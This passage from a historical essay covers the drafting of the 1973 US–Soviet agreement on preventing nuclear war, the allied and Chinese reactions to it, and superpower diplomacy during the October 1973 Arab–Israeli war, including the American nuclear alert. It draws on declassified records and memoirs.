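| Summer 1972 | Soviet | A similar renunciation, with protection for each side's allies |
| October 1972 | American | An intention to work toward binding obligations that would preclude the use of nuclear weapons |
| Before May 1973 | Soviet | A solemn agreement to remove the danger of nuclear war and of the use of nuclear weapons |
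| May 1973 | Joint, after Kissinger's talks in Moscow | Removing the danger is "an objective", tied to refraining from the threat or use of force |

By the fourth row of the table, Moscow had already given up a good deal, since a promise to remove a danger is much looser than a promise not to fire a weapon. The Americans still turned the obligation into an objective and made three other changes to the opening articles. All three appear in the annotated May draft that the CIA released.

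They replaced a promise to "do all that is necessary" to exclude nuclear war with a promise to "act in such a manner as to" exclude it. The new wording makes it much harder for a critic to point to something necessary that a government has failed to do.

They also extended the pledge to nuclear war between either superpower and a third country. The Soviet draft had covered only nuclear war between the two superpowers, so a Soviet strike on China would not have breached it.

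The most important American change made the nuclear pledge conditional. In the Soviet draft, the commitment on nuclear weapons could stand by itself. The Americans linked it to the second article, on refraining from the threat or use of force, so that each depended on the other. If Soviet tanks crossed into West Germany, the Soviet version would still require the United States to keep its nuclear weapons out of the war. Under the linked version, the Soviet Union would already have broken the condition, and Washington could argue that its own pledge no longer applied. Kissinger told the Chinese that the objective of not using nuclear weapons could be realized only if both sides renounced the use of any force. This is very close to existing NATO doctrine, in which nuclear weapons deter all war.

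The blog's newspaper story gives Brimelow too much credit for the central sentence of Article I, in which the parties promise to prevent situations that could cause "a dangerous exacerbation of their relations". The same phrase is in the second of the Basic Principles, and Kissinger told Brimelow in April that the article came from there "almost verbatim". Brimelow seems to have been skilled at arranging other people's sentences so that they committed nobody to very much.

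The 1973 agreement did not satisfy Moscow for long. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev proposed a treaty that would bar both countries from using nuclear weapons against each other or anyone else. According to a summary of the American memorandum, President Ford expressed interest and asked whether it would cover tactical or strategic attacks, and the two agreed to keep talking. Brezhnev probably would not have asked again if he thought the 1973 agreement had already given him what he wanted.

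### What Moscow hoped to gain

In April 1973 Trend asked Kissinger why the Russians attached so much importance to the agreement. Kissinger did not answer and went on to talk about when to tell NATO.

The Soviets clearly attached great importance to the nuclear agreement. In early March, according to the U.S. Department of State, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that a Middle East settlement was "the second most important unfinished problem"; the first was presumably this agreement. By mid-April, Kissinger was telling the British that Moscow had dropped the Middle East and was pressing for almost nothing but the agreement. Dobrynin was also arguing for the first time that the agreement was a major matter of Soviet domestic policy. On 5 May, Kissinger met Brezhnev at Zavidovo, outside Moscow, and the agreement took up most of their first session. According to the U.S. Department of State, they mentioned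 limits on strategic arms only in connection with it.

One explanation is that Moscow wanted recognition as an equal. Soviet officials came close to saying so. After the signing, Brezhnev spoke of the two countries undertaking a "special responsibility" for universal peace, and Soviet commentators ranked the agreement first among the twenty or so that the two sides had signed since May 1972. Kleiman took this to mean that Moscow, having won parity in missiles in SALT, now claimed parity in managing crises too. A recognized right to take part would let Moscow object when Washington tried to settle the Middle East or Berlin without it.

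American officials suspected less friendly motives. Kissinger told the British that the Soviets wanted to weaken America's ties with Japan and Europe, isolate China and avoid isolation themselves. Brimelow had a report that Brezhnev had told the Czechs in Prague that détente must last until about 1985, by which time the Warsaw Pact would be strong enough to dictate its own terms. Kissinger did not take this entirely at face value. He said a three-year plan would have been an operational document, but a twelve-year one looked like an alibi, presumably for communists who disliked détente. He also thought that what began as a tactic could "turn into the real thing".

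The evidence for a motive directed at China is more specific. Brezhnev took Kissinger hunting during the May visit and told him that their two countries had a joint obligation to keep China from becoming a big nuclear power. He said the Americans could have any friends they liked, but Moscow and Washington should be partners. Kissinger replied that he recognized no such obligation. Dobrynin later made sure Kissinger understood that Brezhnev had been serious. All this comes from Kissinger's account to Chinese diplomats, in the record that the CIA released, and he had good reason to alarm them. According to Kleiman, Kissinger told Prime Minister Edward Heath a similar story in London that month, but this is weak corroboration because it comes from the same man.

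Soviet leaders may also have been afraid of nuclear war. Brezhnev raised the subject again in 1974, privately and with a new president, which is some evidence that he wanted more from it than a quarrel inside NATO. Moscow could have feared war, wanted equal status and hoped to weaken Washington's ties with other countries all at once. The evidence is strongest for the wish for equal status, since Moscow openly claimed that recognition. The idea that it deliberately tried to weaken those ties rests more on American inference, although the Soviet drafts would certainly have had that effect.

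### What Washington hoped to gain

In the American notes on the May draft, the administration's first objective was a text whose violation would breach an understanding with Moscow, and so justify American action against Soviet attempts at "hegemony". Kissinger told the Chinese that if the Soviet Union attacked someone after years of growing tension, people would argue about who had started it, but if it attacked during a signed peace, nobody could be confused. The agreement would also gain time and give the United States a legal basis for helping a country with which it had no alliance, mainly China.

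This should be discounted a little because Kissinger was selling the agreement to the people it worried most. But he had made much the same argument to the British four weeks earlier, when he said that a Soviet attack would let Washington prove that "they have broken something with us". He seems to have believed it. Nixon was more skeptical about the value of proving a breach. "Every war starts by breaking a treaty," he told his press secretary, Ron Ziegler, on the day he signed. The standard gave Washington an argument to use after a Soviet attack, but Washington would still have needed troops to respond.

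Domestic politics mattered at least as much. Kissinger told the British that he hated to think where the administration would be if it had faced great problems with Moscow and Beijing on top of the war in Vietnam. He also thought that giving up détente would lead to "unilateral disarmament", meaning that Congress and the public would cut defense anyway and get nothing from Moscow in return. In his view, the administration had to be seen pursuing peace to keep its army in Europe.

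The Basic Principles were part of a summit that Nixon badly wanted in an election year. In a cable sent during his visit, Kissinger considered how good news from Moscow would help to cover harsher measures in Vietnam. In 1973 strategic arms mattered more. On a tape from 3 May that is hard to make out, Nixon appears to describe the nuclear agreement as something they had to do for the sake of SALT. There is less evidence that either accord led to Soviet concessions on Vietnam or arms.

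Some European officials told Kleiman that Brezhnev had taken advantage of Watergate, which made Nixon eager for a harmonious summit. Watergate may have made Nixon keener to have something to sign in June 1973, but it cannot explain why he was negotiating. By August 1972, well before the scandal seriously weakened him, he had already decided not to rebuff Brezhnev, and the terms moved in America's favor in the following months.

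### How the allies read the agreement

Washington had told hardly anyone about the talks. A West German minister complained to Kleiman that only Heath, Chancellor Willy Brandt and President Georges Pompidou of France had learned of them, in the final stages, and that they had been sworn to secrecy. Brandt kept the secret even from his own foreign and defense ministers. The minister evidently did not know that British officials had been helping with the text since the previous summer. When Kissinger had asked in April what they should say about having consulted Britain, Trend had answered "Nothing". They agreed that the NATO Council should hear about the agreement shortly before Brezhnev's visit.

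West Germany worried that if Soviet forces attacked it, the consultation clause would make Washington talk to Moscow before defending its ally. On 25 June Kissinger again pointed to Article VI, and added that the clause was a restraint on diplomacy and "not a guide to action" once that restraint had failed and war had begun. This did not entirely settle the matter. Foreign Minister Walter Scheel made a surprise trip to Washington on 11 July, and Defense Minister Georg Leber raised the question again within a week. Leber came home saying he had been assured that the agreement would become invalid the moment a NATO member was attacked, and that an attack on one ally would still count as an attack on all.

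That deals with a clear-cut invasion, but it does less for an ambiguous case, such as a border clash in which each side blames the other, or another dispute over access to Berlin. Kissinger had told reporters on 22 June that such an agreement might have prevented several of the earlier Berlin crises. He meant this as a point in the agreement's favor, but to a West German it suggested that Moscow and Washington would have handled Berlin between themselves. Kleiman also found that Kissinger, as a Harvard professor in 1961, had written that separate conversations with Soviet leaders raised the possibility of bilateral arrangements and inherently created distrust among allies.

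Europeans had a larger fear that the American nuclear guarantee was weakening regardless of the agreement. Kissinger had said in April that the West no longer had the nuclear predominance that once let it rely almost wholly on massive retaliation. The agreement did not change the nuclear balance, but its timing made Europeans wonder whether Washington was preparing to do less for them.

The French objected to what they saw as a US–Soviet condominium, and they had a particular grievance. Between 1958 and 1962, President Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly proposed that the United States consult France and Britain about nuclear dangers anywhere in the world. Washington had refused, but had now promised the Soviet Union something very similar. Americans replied that the agreement merely put existing practice on paper, since Moscow had contacted Washington over the hot line as soon as the 1967 Arab–Israeli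 war began. They also said that Washington had kept out of the text any implied right to interfere in other countries' conflicts. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that the agreement did "not mean a hell of a lot."

The charge was too strong if it meant that Washington and Moscow had agreed to run the world together, since Kissinger had resisted the joint group and refused to partner with Brezhnev against China. But it had some basis. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their own dominance, and that both feared these challenges could lead to war. An ally that posed such a challenge could object to this even if it accepted all of Kissinger's assurances.

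### China's objections

Kissinger kept the Chinese better informed than most of NATO. He told their diplomats in May that he had given them every previous draft, and he went through the changes with them. He also told them that "we don't need a treaty" for a US–Soviet condominium and that Washington had already turned down many such offers. According to the notes he handed over, the United States would count the Shanghai Communiqué, which Nixon had signed in China in 1972, among the agreements mentioned in the preamble. Kissinger said Gromyko had complained that the Americans acted as China's lawyer whenever third countries came up.

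The Chinese government was not persuaded. *Cable to David K. E. Bruce from Henry A. Kissinger* (1973) contains a letter from Nixon for the American envoy in Beijing to pass to Premier Zhou Enlai. In it, Nixon acknowledged that the two sides differed over the agreement's consequences, "though not in the purposes it is supposed to serve". His assurances suggest what the Chinese had objected to. He denied that the agreement gave either superpower special rights. He promised to oppose any policy aimed at hegemony or at isolating China, and said that the United States would not change its UN vote on a Soviet-sponsored proposal to ban nuclear weapons. He repeated the argument that any Soviet resort to force would now violate the agreement and create a legal basis for resistance.

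Kleiman made a decent case against that argument in October 1973. Soviet leaders frightened enough to destroy China's nuclear installations would not stop because of a pledge to Washington. They might even use the pledge, since they could consult the Americans shortly before attacking and then say that they had done what Article IV required and were free to act. Kissinger rejected this reading, telling reporters that it was hard to imagine an attack on China that would not endanger international peace, and that such an attack would therefore be inconsistent with the agreement.

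Washington and Beijing never agreed on a way to settle China's worries. In April, Trend thought that Article I protected the Chinese, but Kissinger answered, "I don't know if they want to be protected." On 29 May, Kissinger offered the Chinese a formal declaration, which they hesitated to sign. Nixon therefore wrote to Zhou with a unilateral promise about any consultations that could affect China's interests. It is not obvious how he would have kept it, since four days later he signed an agreement to consult Moscow immediately if a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and China seemed likely.

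## What happened between the superpowers in the October 1973 war?

Late on 23 June 1973, the day after he signed the 1973 agreement, Brezhnev warned Nixon at Nixon's house in San Clemente, California, that war might break out in the Middle East. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, summarizes the conversation, which Kissinger recorded. Brezhnev said the superpowers had to get negotiations started. He wanted to agree on principles for a settlement, including guarantees that Israel would withdraw from Arab land. Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights since the war of June 1967. Nixon agreed that the matter was of the "highest urgency" but would not decide anything that evening. Kissinger, irritated, noted that it was "typical of Soviets to spring on us at last moment".

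Brezhnev's warning was a forecast. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had decided in October 1972 to go to war, but Moscow did not know this until a few days before the attack. The warning had little effect. Five days after the San Clemente talk, Secretary of State Rogers proposed secret talks between Egypt and Israel. Nixon stopped him, ostensibly because the White House was waiting to hear from Brezhnev. On 10 September, Kissinger told Simcha Dinitz, the Israeli ambassador, that he felt "no immediate pressure" to start negotiations.

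### What Moscow and Washington knew in early October

Soviet relations with Egypt were poor. Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers in mid-1972, although his army still depended on Soviet weapons. According to The Cairo Review (2023), Moscow could not decide how to work with the Egyptians "until the very last moment".

On 3 October, Sadat told Vladimir Vinogradov, the Soviet ambassador in Cairo, that war was imminent, but he did not give a date. Moscow did not learn when the attack would start until the morning of 6 October. These details come from a Soviet news agency man in Cairo who talked to American diplomats as the war was ending. The diplomats suspected him of working for the KGB. Burr could not confirm everything he said, but Soviet behavior fits his story. There is less evidence about what Syria told Moscow.

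By 4 October, the Soviets were starting to fly the families of their advisers out of Egypt and Syria. Israeli and American intelligence noticed, but neither drew the right conclusion. In a memorandum on the morning of 6 October, William Quandt, a Middle East specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that Moscow might have "gotten wind" of an attack, or that the Arabs might have quarreled with the Soviets. American intelligence thought a quarrel more plausible because it assumed that Egypt and Syria would not start a war they were bound to lose. The official postmortem that December, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called the analysts' conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

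Moscow did not tell Washington what it had learned, but Israel passed on its worries. On 5 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir sent a message asking Kissinger, who had just replaced Rogers as secretary of state, to assure the Arabs and the Soviets that Israel was not planning to attack. Kissinger was in New York for the UN General Assembly and apparently did not see the message until the next day.

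An aide woke Kissinger in New York at six that morning with a cable from the American ambassador in Israel, who reported that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin and asked Moscow to hold its clients back. He also told the Israelis not to strike first, and relayed their promise to Dobrynin and the Egyptian foreign minister. The attack began at two in the afternoon in Cairo, eight in the morning in New York, so Moscow would have had less than two hours to stop the war even if it had wanted to.

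### The first days

Dobrynin's records of his talks with the Americans often show a side of the conversation missing from the American files. His entry for 6 October, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973), describes an angry telephone call. Kissinger said the evacuation of Soviet families proved that Moscow had known about the attack, and that Soviet leaders had had "convenient occasions" to tell Nixon in confidence. Dobrynin rejected this and said Moscow had neither directed nor encouraged the war, but he recorded no explanation for the evacuation.

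Kissinger called again about an hour later, in a calmer mood. He said the American military was certain Israel would throw the Arabs back by 9 or 10 October and might then advance toward Cairo and Damascus, so Moscow should persuade its friends to stop now and return to the old lines. Dobrynin suspected the forecast was partly meant as pressure, but he too thought the Arabs should turn their early success into political gain while they could. He also warned Moscow against letting the Americans arrange a settlement alone.

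That evening Kissinger spoke much more frankly to Huang Zhen, China's representative in Washington. He said the American objective was "to prevent the Soviets from getting a dominant position in the Middle East", and that he wanted the Arabs to learn that nobody could reach his goals with Soviet help. In a paper for that day's crisis meeting, his staff had asked how Washington could best use the war to reduce Soviet influence.

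*Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (Israelyan, 1995) gives the fullest account of Soviet thinking. Victor Israelyan was a senior ambassador on Gromyko's staff and belonged to a small group that worked on the crisis. He wrote from notes, memory and interviews with other officials, as a review in the *Middle East Journal* pointed out, so the book has the weaknesses of any memoir written two decades later. Burr relies on it heavily for the Soviet side. In that account, Brezhnev and his colleagues thought the attack was a "gross miscalculation" because they expected the Arabs to lose. They wanted a ceasefire from the start, but they wanted to keep their influence in the region and could not let Egypt and Syria collapse.

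The American forecast was wrong. On the morning of 9 October, Dinitz told Kissinger that Israel had lost more than 400 tanks to the Egyptians and 100 to the Syrians. Kissinger asked him how that was possible.

### Soviet appeals to other Arab governments

On the night of 8 October, the Soviet ambassador in Algiers gave President Houari Boumedienne a message from Brezhnev, which Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* (1973) reproduces. Brezhnev blamed the fighting entirely on Israel's leaders, who he said were continuing the aggression they had begun in 1967.

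The next day Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin about Jordan, which had stayed out of the war. According to a report from Amman, the Soviet chargé d'affaires had urged King Hussein to join Egypt and Syria. Dobrynin replied that he knew nothing about the conversation and doubted that Kissinger had understood it correctly, but added that the Arabs were fighting a just war. Late that evening they argued again. Kissinger said events could get out of control if each superpower encouraged its clients to fight on. Dobrynin thought Nixon had "hit the roof" that morning and then told Kissinger to smooth things over.

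Moscow replied formally through Dobrynin on 10 October. It did not deny the approach to Jordan but professed surprise at the complaint, saying it had always been open about its support for the Arab struggle. Dobrynin was also to ask why the American Sixth Fleet was moving about the eastern Mediterranean without anyone having told the Soviets. The evidence about what the chargé told the king is secondhand, so it is hard to know whether he asked Jordan to fight or only to show solidarity.

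### The two airlifts

Soviet leaders decided early in the war to fly arms to Egypt and Syria. By 10 October, Greek, Israeli and American intelligence had detected the flights, and the Israelis guessed that the main cargo was missiles. Soviet leaders thought generous help would raise their standing in the Arab world. The airlift also gave Egypt and Syria a reason to keep fighting, which made a ceasefire harder to arrange.

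American supplies began more quietly. On 9 October, Nixon approved almost everything on Israel's list of ammunition and other consumables, and promised to replace aircraft and tanks if the need became acute. Israeli airliners with their markings painted over were to collect the cargo, but reporters soon saw an Israeli Boeing 707 loading missiles and bombs in Norfolk, Virginia. Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then tried to charter American civilian aircraft, but the companies did not want to get involved. On 13 October, Nixon ordered the US military to fly the supplies itself.

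Two days later, the State Department reported that the Pentagon had scheduled seventeen flights a day and approved 25,000 tons for shipment. By commonly cited estimates, the American airlift had delivered about 22,000 tons when it ended in mid-November, and the Soviet airlift delivered about 15,000 tons.

Each government presented its airlift as a response to something else. Kissinger wrote to King Faisal of Saudi Arabia that the Soviet airlift and Moscow's poor cooperation over a ceasefire had made the American decision inevitable. But the reason he gave his own staff was that, once the attempt at a ceasefire had failed, he wanted the war to go on until the Arabs, not Washington, had to ask for one. Israelyan thought both superpowers were trying to help clients who were in trouble. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, told the National Assembly that Brezhnev and Kissinger were "shaking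 hands while sending thousands of tons of arms by air". Kissinger had the State Department protest to the French ambassador.

The Arab oil producers reacted more strongly. They were already angry about the airlift, and when the administration announced a $2.2 billion aid package for Israel, they cut off oil to the United States.

### The first attempts at a ceasefire

Washington and Moscow both proposed a ceasefire during the first week, but rarely the same one at the same time.

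At first Kissinger wanted the armies to return to the lines of 5 October, which would have made Egypt and Syria give up all their gains. He also promised Israel's foreign minister not to hurry to the Security Council, so that Israel could recover the ground first. On 10 October, the Soviet embassy delivered a paper to Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, saying that Moscow would now accept a ceasefire "in place", with each army staying where it was. A third country would have to introduce the resolution, and the Soviet Union would not vote for it, so that it would not have to press its clients openly. Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned that day, and Kissinger used this as a pretext to delay his answer and give Israel time. He told Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that everything depended on pushing back to the prewar lines quickly, because he could not stall forever.

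Israel had begun to gain ground by the time it was ready to accept a ceasefire in place, and Sadat refused. According to Burr, Moscow thought Sadat's refusal a "gross political and strategic blunder". At the end of the month, however, the Egyptian envoy Ismail Fahmy told Kissinger that Egypt had considered stopping, but Moscow had persuaded it to keep fighting by promising more arms. Kissinger told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that he did not particularly believe this, but he would have been unlikely to tell Dobrynin if he did.

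On 13 October, the Soviet leaders changed their terms. In a message that Dobrynin passed on by telephone, they said it was unrealistic to discuss a ceasefire by itself. They wanted the ceasefire resolution to also require Israel to leave all the land it had occupied in 1967, perhaps in stages but within a fixed period.

Kissinger called back the same day with Nixon's answer. As Dobrynin recorded it, Nixon regretted the failure of efforts to end the war without either country "receiving unilateral advantages", a phrase that echoes the Basic Principles. Kissinger said Washington had already refused these terms when Sadat offered them directly. He said the United States would veto such a resolution regardless of the consequences, and would now send arms to Israel. He asked what use the Soviet Union was as a great power if it just did what Sadat wanted. He called this the most serious crisis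 yet in relations between the two leaderships.

Dobrynin thought Kissinger had misjudged how far Moscow would go to spare Nixon a veto. He predicted that Kissinger would explain his mistake to Nixon by saying the Soviets had been insincere.

### Kissinger goes to Moscow

The war then turned against Egypt. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks attacked deeper into Sinai, partly to relieve Syria, and suffered heavy losses. By 16 October a small Israeli force had crossed to the west bank of the Suez Canal, behind the Egyptian front. Three days later Israel had more than 200 tanks there.

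Soviet messages became more urgent. On the evening of 18 October, Dobrynin gave Kissinger a new draft that combined a ceasefire in place with a phased Israeli withdrawal. Moscow offered to guarantee both in writing, together with the United States. In a separate note to his own government, Dobrynin suggested inviting Kissinger to Moscow. He thought the invitation would flatter Kissinger, emphasize the Soviet role and also force him to postpone a trip to Beijing.

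Brezhnev's invitation, in a letter to Nixon, reached Kissinger at 11:45 the next morning. Kissinger was ready to leave that night. He told Schlesinger and the heads of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs that the trip would delay a ceasefire by a few days and let the Soviets save face.

As part of this plan, Kissinger had hoped to gain time by referring questions back to Washington, but Nixon spoiled this by writing to Brezhnev that Kissinger had "full authority" to make commitments. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon on 20 October that he understood Kissinger's commitments would have the president's full support. *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973) documents the Soviet embassy's handover of that letter.

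After his first meeting with Brezhnev that night, Kissinger received another unwelcome message. Nixon wanted the two superpowers to agree on the outlines of a permanent peace and then make their clients accept it. This was close to what Brezhnev had asked for at San Clemente. Kissinger replied to Scowcroft that the plan would "totally wreck" what bargaining leverage he had left, and ignored it.

Kissinger and Brezhnev drafted the ceasefire resolution in four hours on 21 October. Sadat had been "begging" for a ceasefire, and the Politburo had met that morning to discuss his reports, but the Soviets kept this from Kissinger. The Soviets dropped their demand for a schedule of withdrawal. The text called for a ceasefire in place, for the parties to carry out Resolution 242, the Security Council's ambiguous formula of 1967, and for negotiations "under appropriate auspices". Brezhnev took "auspices"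 to mean that both superpowers would participate actively in the negotiations. Kissinger said they would take part at the opening and at critical points.

They had agreed that the Security Council should act by midnight in New York, but Kissinger told the American ambassador to the UN to proceed "at a deliberate pace". Because his communications had broken down, his messages to the Israelis arrived several hours late. To make up for the delay, he cabled Dinitz that he would understand if Israel needed "some additional time for military dispositions" and that he could accept a slightly late ceasefire.

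The Security Council adopted the text as Resolution 338 in the early hours of 22 October, and the ceasefire was due to start twelve hours later.

### The ceasefire collapses

Kissinger flew from Moscow to Israel, where he met Meir early that afternoon. He told her there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if Israeli forces moved during the night, while he was in the air. General David Elazar, the army chief of staff, then told him that his forces had not managed to finish off Egypt's Third Army, which held the southern end of the canal's east bank, but could probably do it in two or three days. Kissinger asked about details and raised no objection. He later wrote that he had "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

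The shooting stopped at 7:12 that evening, Cairo time, twenty minutes late, and soon started again. Each side accused the other of breaking the ceasefire, and it is still unclear who broke it first. But Israel sent very large forces across the canal during the night and began to surround the Third Army. Meir told the American ambassador on 23 October that her troops had orders to keep fighting until the Egyptians stopped.

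Kissinger was back in Washington when he heard the news at four that morning. At 10:40, Yuli Vorontsov of the Soviet embassy telephoned to read him a protest from Brezhnev, the first message Brezhnev had addressed to him. That afternoon Brezhnev sent Nixon two messages on the hot line. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, he reminded Nixon that they had pledged "jointly as guarantor-countries" to see the ceasefire carried out, and added that the reason Israel had been able to commit this treachery was "more obvious to you". According to people around him, Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had "fooled us" by striking a secret bargain with the Israelis during his visit. This was a reasonable guess, although Brezhnev did not know about the conversation with Meir.

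Nixon replied on the hot line the same day that the Egyptians might be at fault, and that he had insisted on an immediate halt to Israeli operations. The Security Council passed a second resolution, 339, which called for both armies to return to the positions they held when the first ceasefire began and provided for UN observers. The Americans co-sponsored it, but Kissinger did not want Israel to have to give up much ground. The next day, he told Dinitz that he had instructed the American ambassador at the UN "to delay and confuse" the question of the original line.

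At his staff meeting on the afternoon of 23 October, Kissinger called the trouble a "little flap" and did not mention the hot line messages. He also said that, without the close relationship with Moscow, the war "could have easily escalated".

### Brezhnev's letter of 24 October

On the morning of 24 October, Dobrynin read Kissinger another angry letter from Brezhnev, who reported new Israeli attacks. Nixon's reply, which reached the Soviet embassy at one o'clock, passed on Israel's assurance that its forces had not advanced since seven that morning. But Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, told Kissinger that Israel had "no real interest" in stopping.

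Sadat meanwhile appealed publicly for American and Soviet troops or observers to enforce the ceasefire. In the early evening, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would support a resolution to send them. Kissinger urged him not to, saying "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one." At 8:55 p.m., the White House told Sadat through a secret channel that the United States would veto any such resolution.

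Just before ten, Dobrynin telephoned again and dictated a letter to Nixon that had just arrived from Moscow. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) wrote that Israeli forces had fought their way into the city of Suez, and proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Nixon could not agree, the Soviet Union would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Brezhnev went on to say that joint action would be a good example of the two countries' understanding, and that everyone who favored détente would welcome it. He asked for an immediate and clear reply.

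Brezhnev's literal threat was only to consider acting alone, and he did not specify what steps he would take. But he had written about troops in the previous paragraph, so readers in Washington could hardly ignore the possibility that he meant troops here too.

Israelyan later called the letter an overreaction. Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting alone, hoping it would make the Americans restrain Israel. According to Israelyan, nobody in the Politburo intended to send forces or expected a military response. Brezhnev believed the Israelis were still attacking, although the Americans had reports of a quiet evening. Soviet leaders were relying on Sadat's desperate reports, and poor communications may have kept them from learning that the front had become quieter.

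A letter from the same week helps to explain why Brezhnev may not have weighed his words carefully. On 29 October, Andropov (1973), in *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov*, told him that the leadership was wearing itself out. Almost every morning for two weeks, he wrote, Washington had given assurances that a ceasefire was near. In the afternoon Sadat would call in the Soviet ambassador, say that the front was collapsing and demand immediate help, and Brezhnev would work on the problem until the next morning. Andropov suspected that the Americans and Israelis were doing this deliberately. That seems unlikely, but his account of the leadership's exhaustion is credible.

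### The alert

Kissinger discussed the letter with Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, at 10:20. Four days earlier, Nixon had forced out the special prosecutor investigating him over Watergate, and the House had begun to consider impeachment. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said of the Soviets. Haig agreed that they were taking advantage.

Kissinger and the other senior members of the government's crisis committee then talked into the early morning. At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered American forces to DEFCON ("defense condition") 3, which put nuclear-armed units on what Burr calls the highest state of peacetime alert. At level 2 they would have been ready for imminent nuclear use. As reports came in of Soviet military preparations, the committee also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft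 carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean.

Without the Soviet military's own orders, it is hard to tell how far those preparations went. The committee learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport aircraft in Budapest were getting ready to fly to Egypt. Soviet supply flights to Egypt had also stopped, and Kissinger took this to mean that Moscow needed the planes for troops, though Burr thinks he misread it. Israelyan's denial that anyone meant to intervene concerns the Politburo's intentions. The military may still have made some real preparations, since commanders may ready troops that their leaders don't plan to use.

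Kissinger told Huang Zhen the next day that Brezhnev was bluffing, but years later he said he had not thought so, and that it made no difference because he could not take the risk. Quandt thought it was a bluff, and recalled that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

Nixon's part in the decision is also disputed. In his memoirs, he wrote that Haig told him about the letter and that he asked Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan "a firm reaction". He added that words were not enough and that "even the shock of a military alert" was needed. The Nixon Foundation (2014) follows this version. According to Burr, Nixon was overwhelmed by Watergate, did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the discussions.

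These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Nixon could have heard about the letter from Haig and told him to hold a meeting, but neither read the letter nor attended the meeting. There is no tape to check, because the White House had stopped recording Nixon's conversations in July. At the very least, Kissinger and his colleagues chose the measures that night and wrote to Brezhnev in Nixon's name without showing Nixon their letter.

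### The American reply

That letter reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. on 25 October, six hours after Moorer's order. The committee, writing in Nixon's name, rejected the proposal for joint forces as "not appropriate" and denied that anyone was violating the ceasefire on a significant scale. It warned that unilateral Soviet action would have "incalculable consequences" and would violate the Basic Principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement. It also offered, as a temporary step, to have both countries send a few noncombat personnel to help the UN observers.

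Kissinger had expected the nuclear alert to stay secret, and when he informed NATO he asked the allies to keep his summary confidential. But the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1973), noted in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* that American radio was reporting the alert before Scowcroft telephoned him. He learned of it from the news even though Washington had a hot line and a secret channel to the Soviet leaders.

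Dobrynin angrily called Kissinger and demanded an explanation. Kissinger played down the measures, claimed they were mostly due to domestic considerations, and promised to cancel the alert the next day. This conversation is missing from the volume of telephone transcripts that Kissinger later published.

In his report to Moscow, Dobrynin recommended that the Soviet government publicly ask Washington for its reasons under the consultation clause of the 1973 agreement. He thought this would counter the story that American firmness had made Moscow back down. He also suggested accepting the offer of joint observers.

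Brezhnev took only the second piece of advice. His reply reached Washington at 3:40 that afternoon, and Dobrynin copied it into his journal. Brezhnev did not mention the alert or the 1973 agreement. He wrote that Israeli aircraft had been bombing the city of Ismailia when Nixon's letter arrived, and that he had already sent seventy Soviet representatives to Cairo at Sadat's request to monitor the ceasefire. They had instructions to work with the American observers as soon as the Americans arrived. Kissinger had just told a press conference about the White House's firm response to the Soviet threat. He was plainly pleased with the letter and admitted to Dobrynin that he had hoped for such an answer but had not been sure he would get it.

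By then the Security Council had passed Resolution 340, early that afternoon, demanding an immediate and complete ceasefire and creating a UN force to supervise it. Ultimate70s' *Thursday October 25, 1973* (1973), a digest of that day's news, mentions that countries other than the two superpowers would oversee the truce. This removed the reason for sending Soviet and American troops. The next day Nixon told Brezhnev that events had also made the offer of joint observers obsolete, although Brezhnev had just accepted it.

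The table shows how the main messages traveled after the first ceasefire broke down. Times are for Washington.

| Message | Channel | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, afternoon: Brezhnev to Nixon, protesting Israeli violations | Hot line | Same day, by hot line |
| 24 October, morning: Brezhnev to Nixon, reporting new attacks | Dobrynin reads it to Kissinger | A few hours; letter to the embassy at 1:00 p.m. |
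| 24 October, about 10:00 p.m.: Brezhnev to Nixon, proposing joint forces | Dobrynin dictates it by telephone | 7 hours 40 minutes; letter to the embassy |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m.: reply in Nixon's name | Letter to the embassy | 10 hours; letter through Dobrynin |
| 26 October, late evening: Brezhnev to Nixon, about the Third Army | Hot line | A few hours; hot line at 2:18 a.m. |

Brezhnev did not send his most dangerous letter over the hot line, and Washington took longer to answer it than the earlier protests. U.S. forces went on alert well before Washington sent its written reply.

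### The Third Army and the talk at Camp David

Resolution 340 did not free the Third Army, which was running out of food and water. On 26 October the army tried to break out and failed. That evening Brezhnev asked Nixon over the hot line to make Israel let supplies through. He mentioned the American alert for the first time, and wrote that it had surprised him but would not intimidate the Soviet Union.

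Kissinger had already decided that Israel could not be allowed to destroy the army. About eleven that night, he told Dinitz that the United States would join the other members of the Security Council in taking up the matter unless Israel let nonmilitary supplies through by eight the next morning. Meir would not make a proposal of her own. Sadat then agreed to direct talks between Egyptian and Israeli officers if a supply convoy could pass, and Israel accepted at 6:20 a.m. on 27 October. The officers first met the next day, at kilometer 101 on the Cairo–Suez road.

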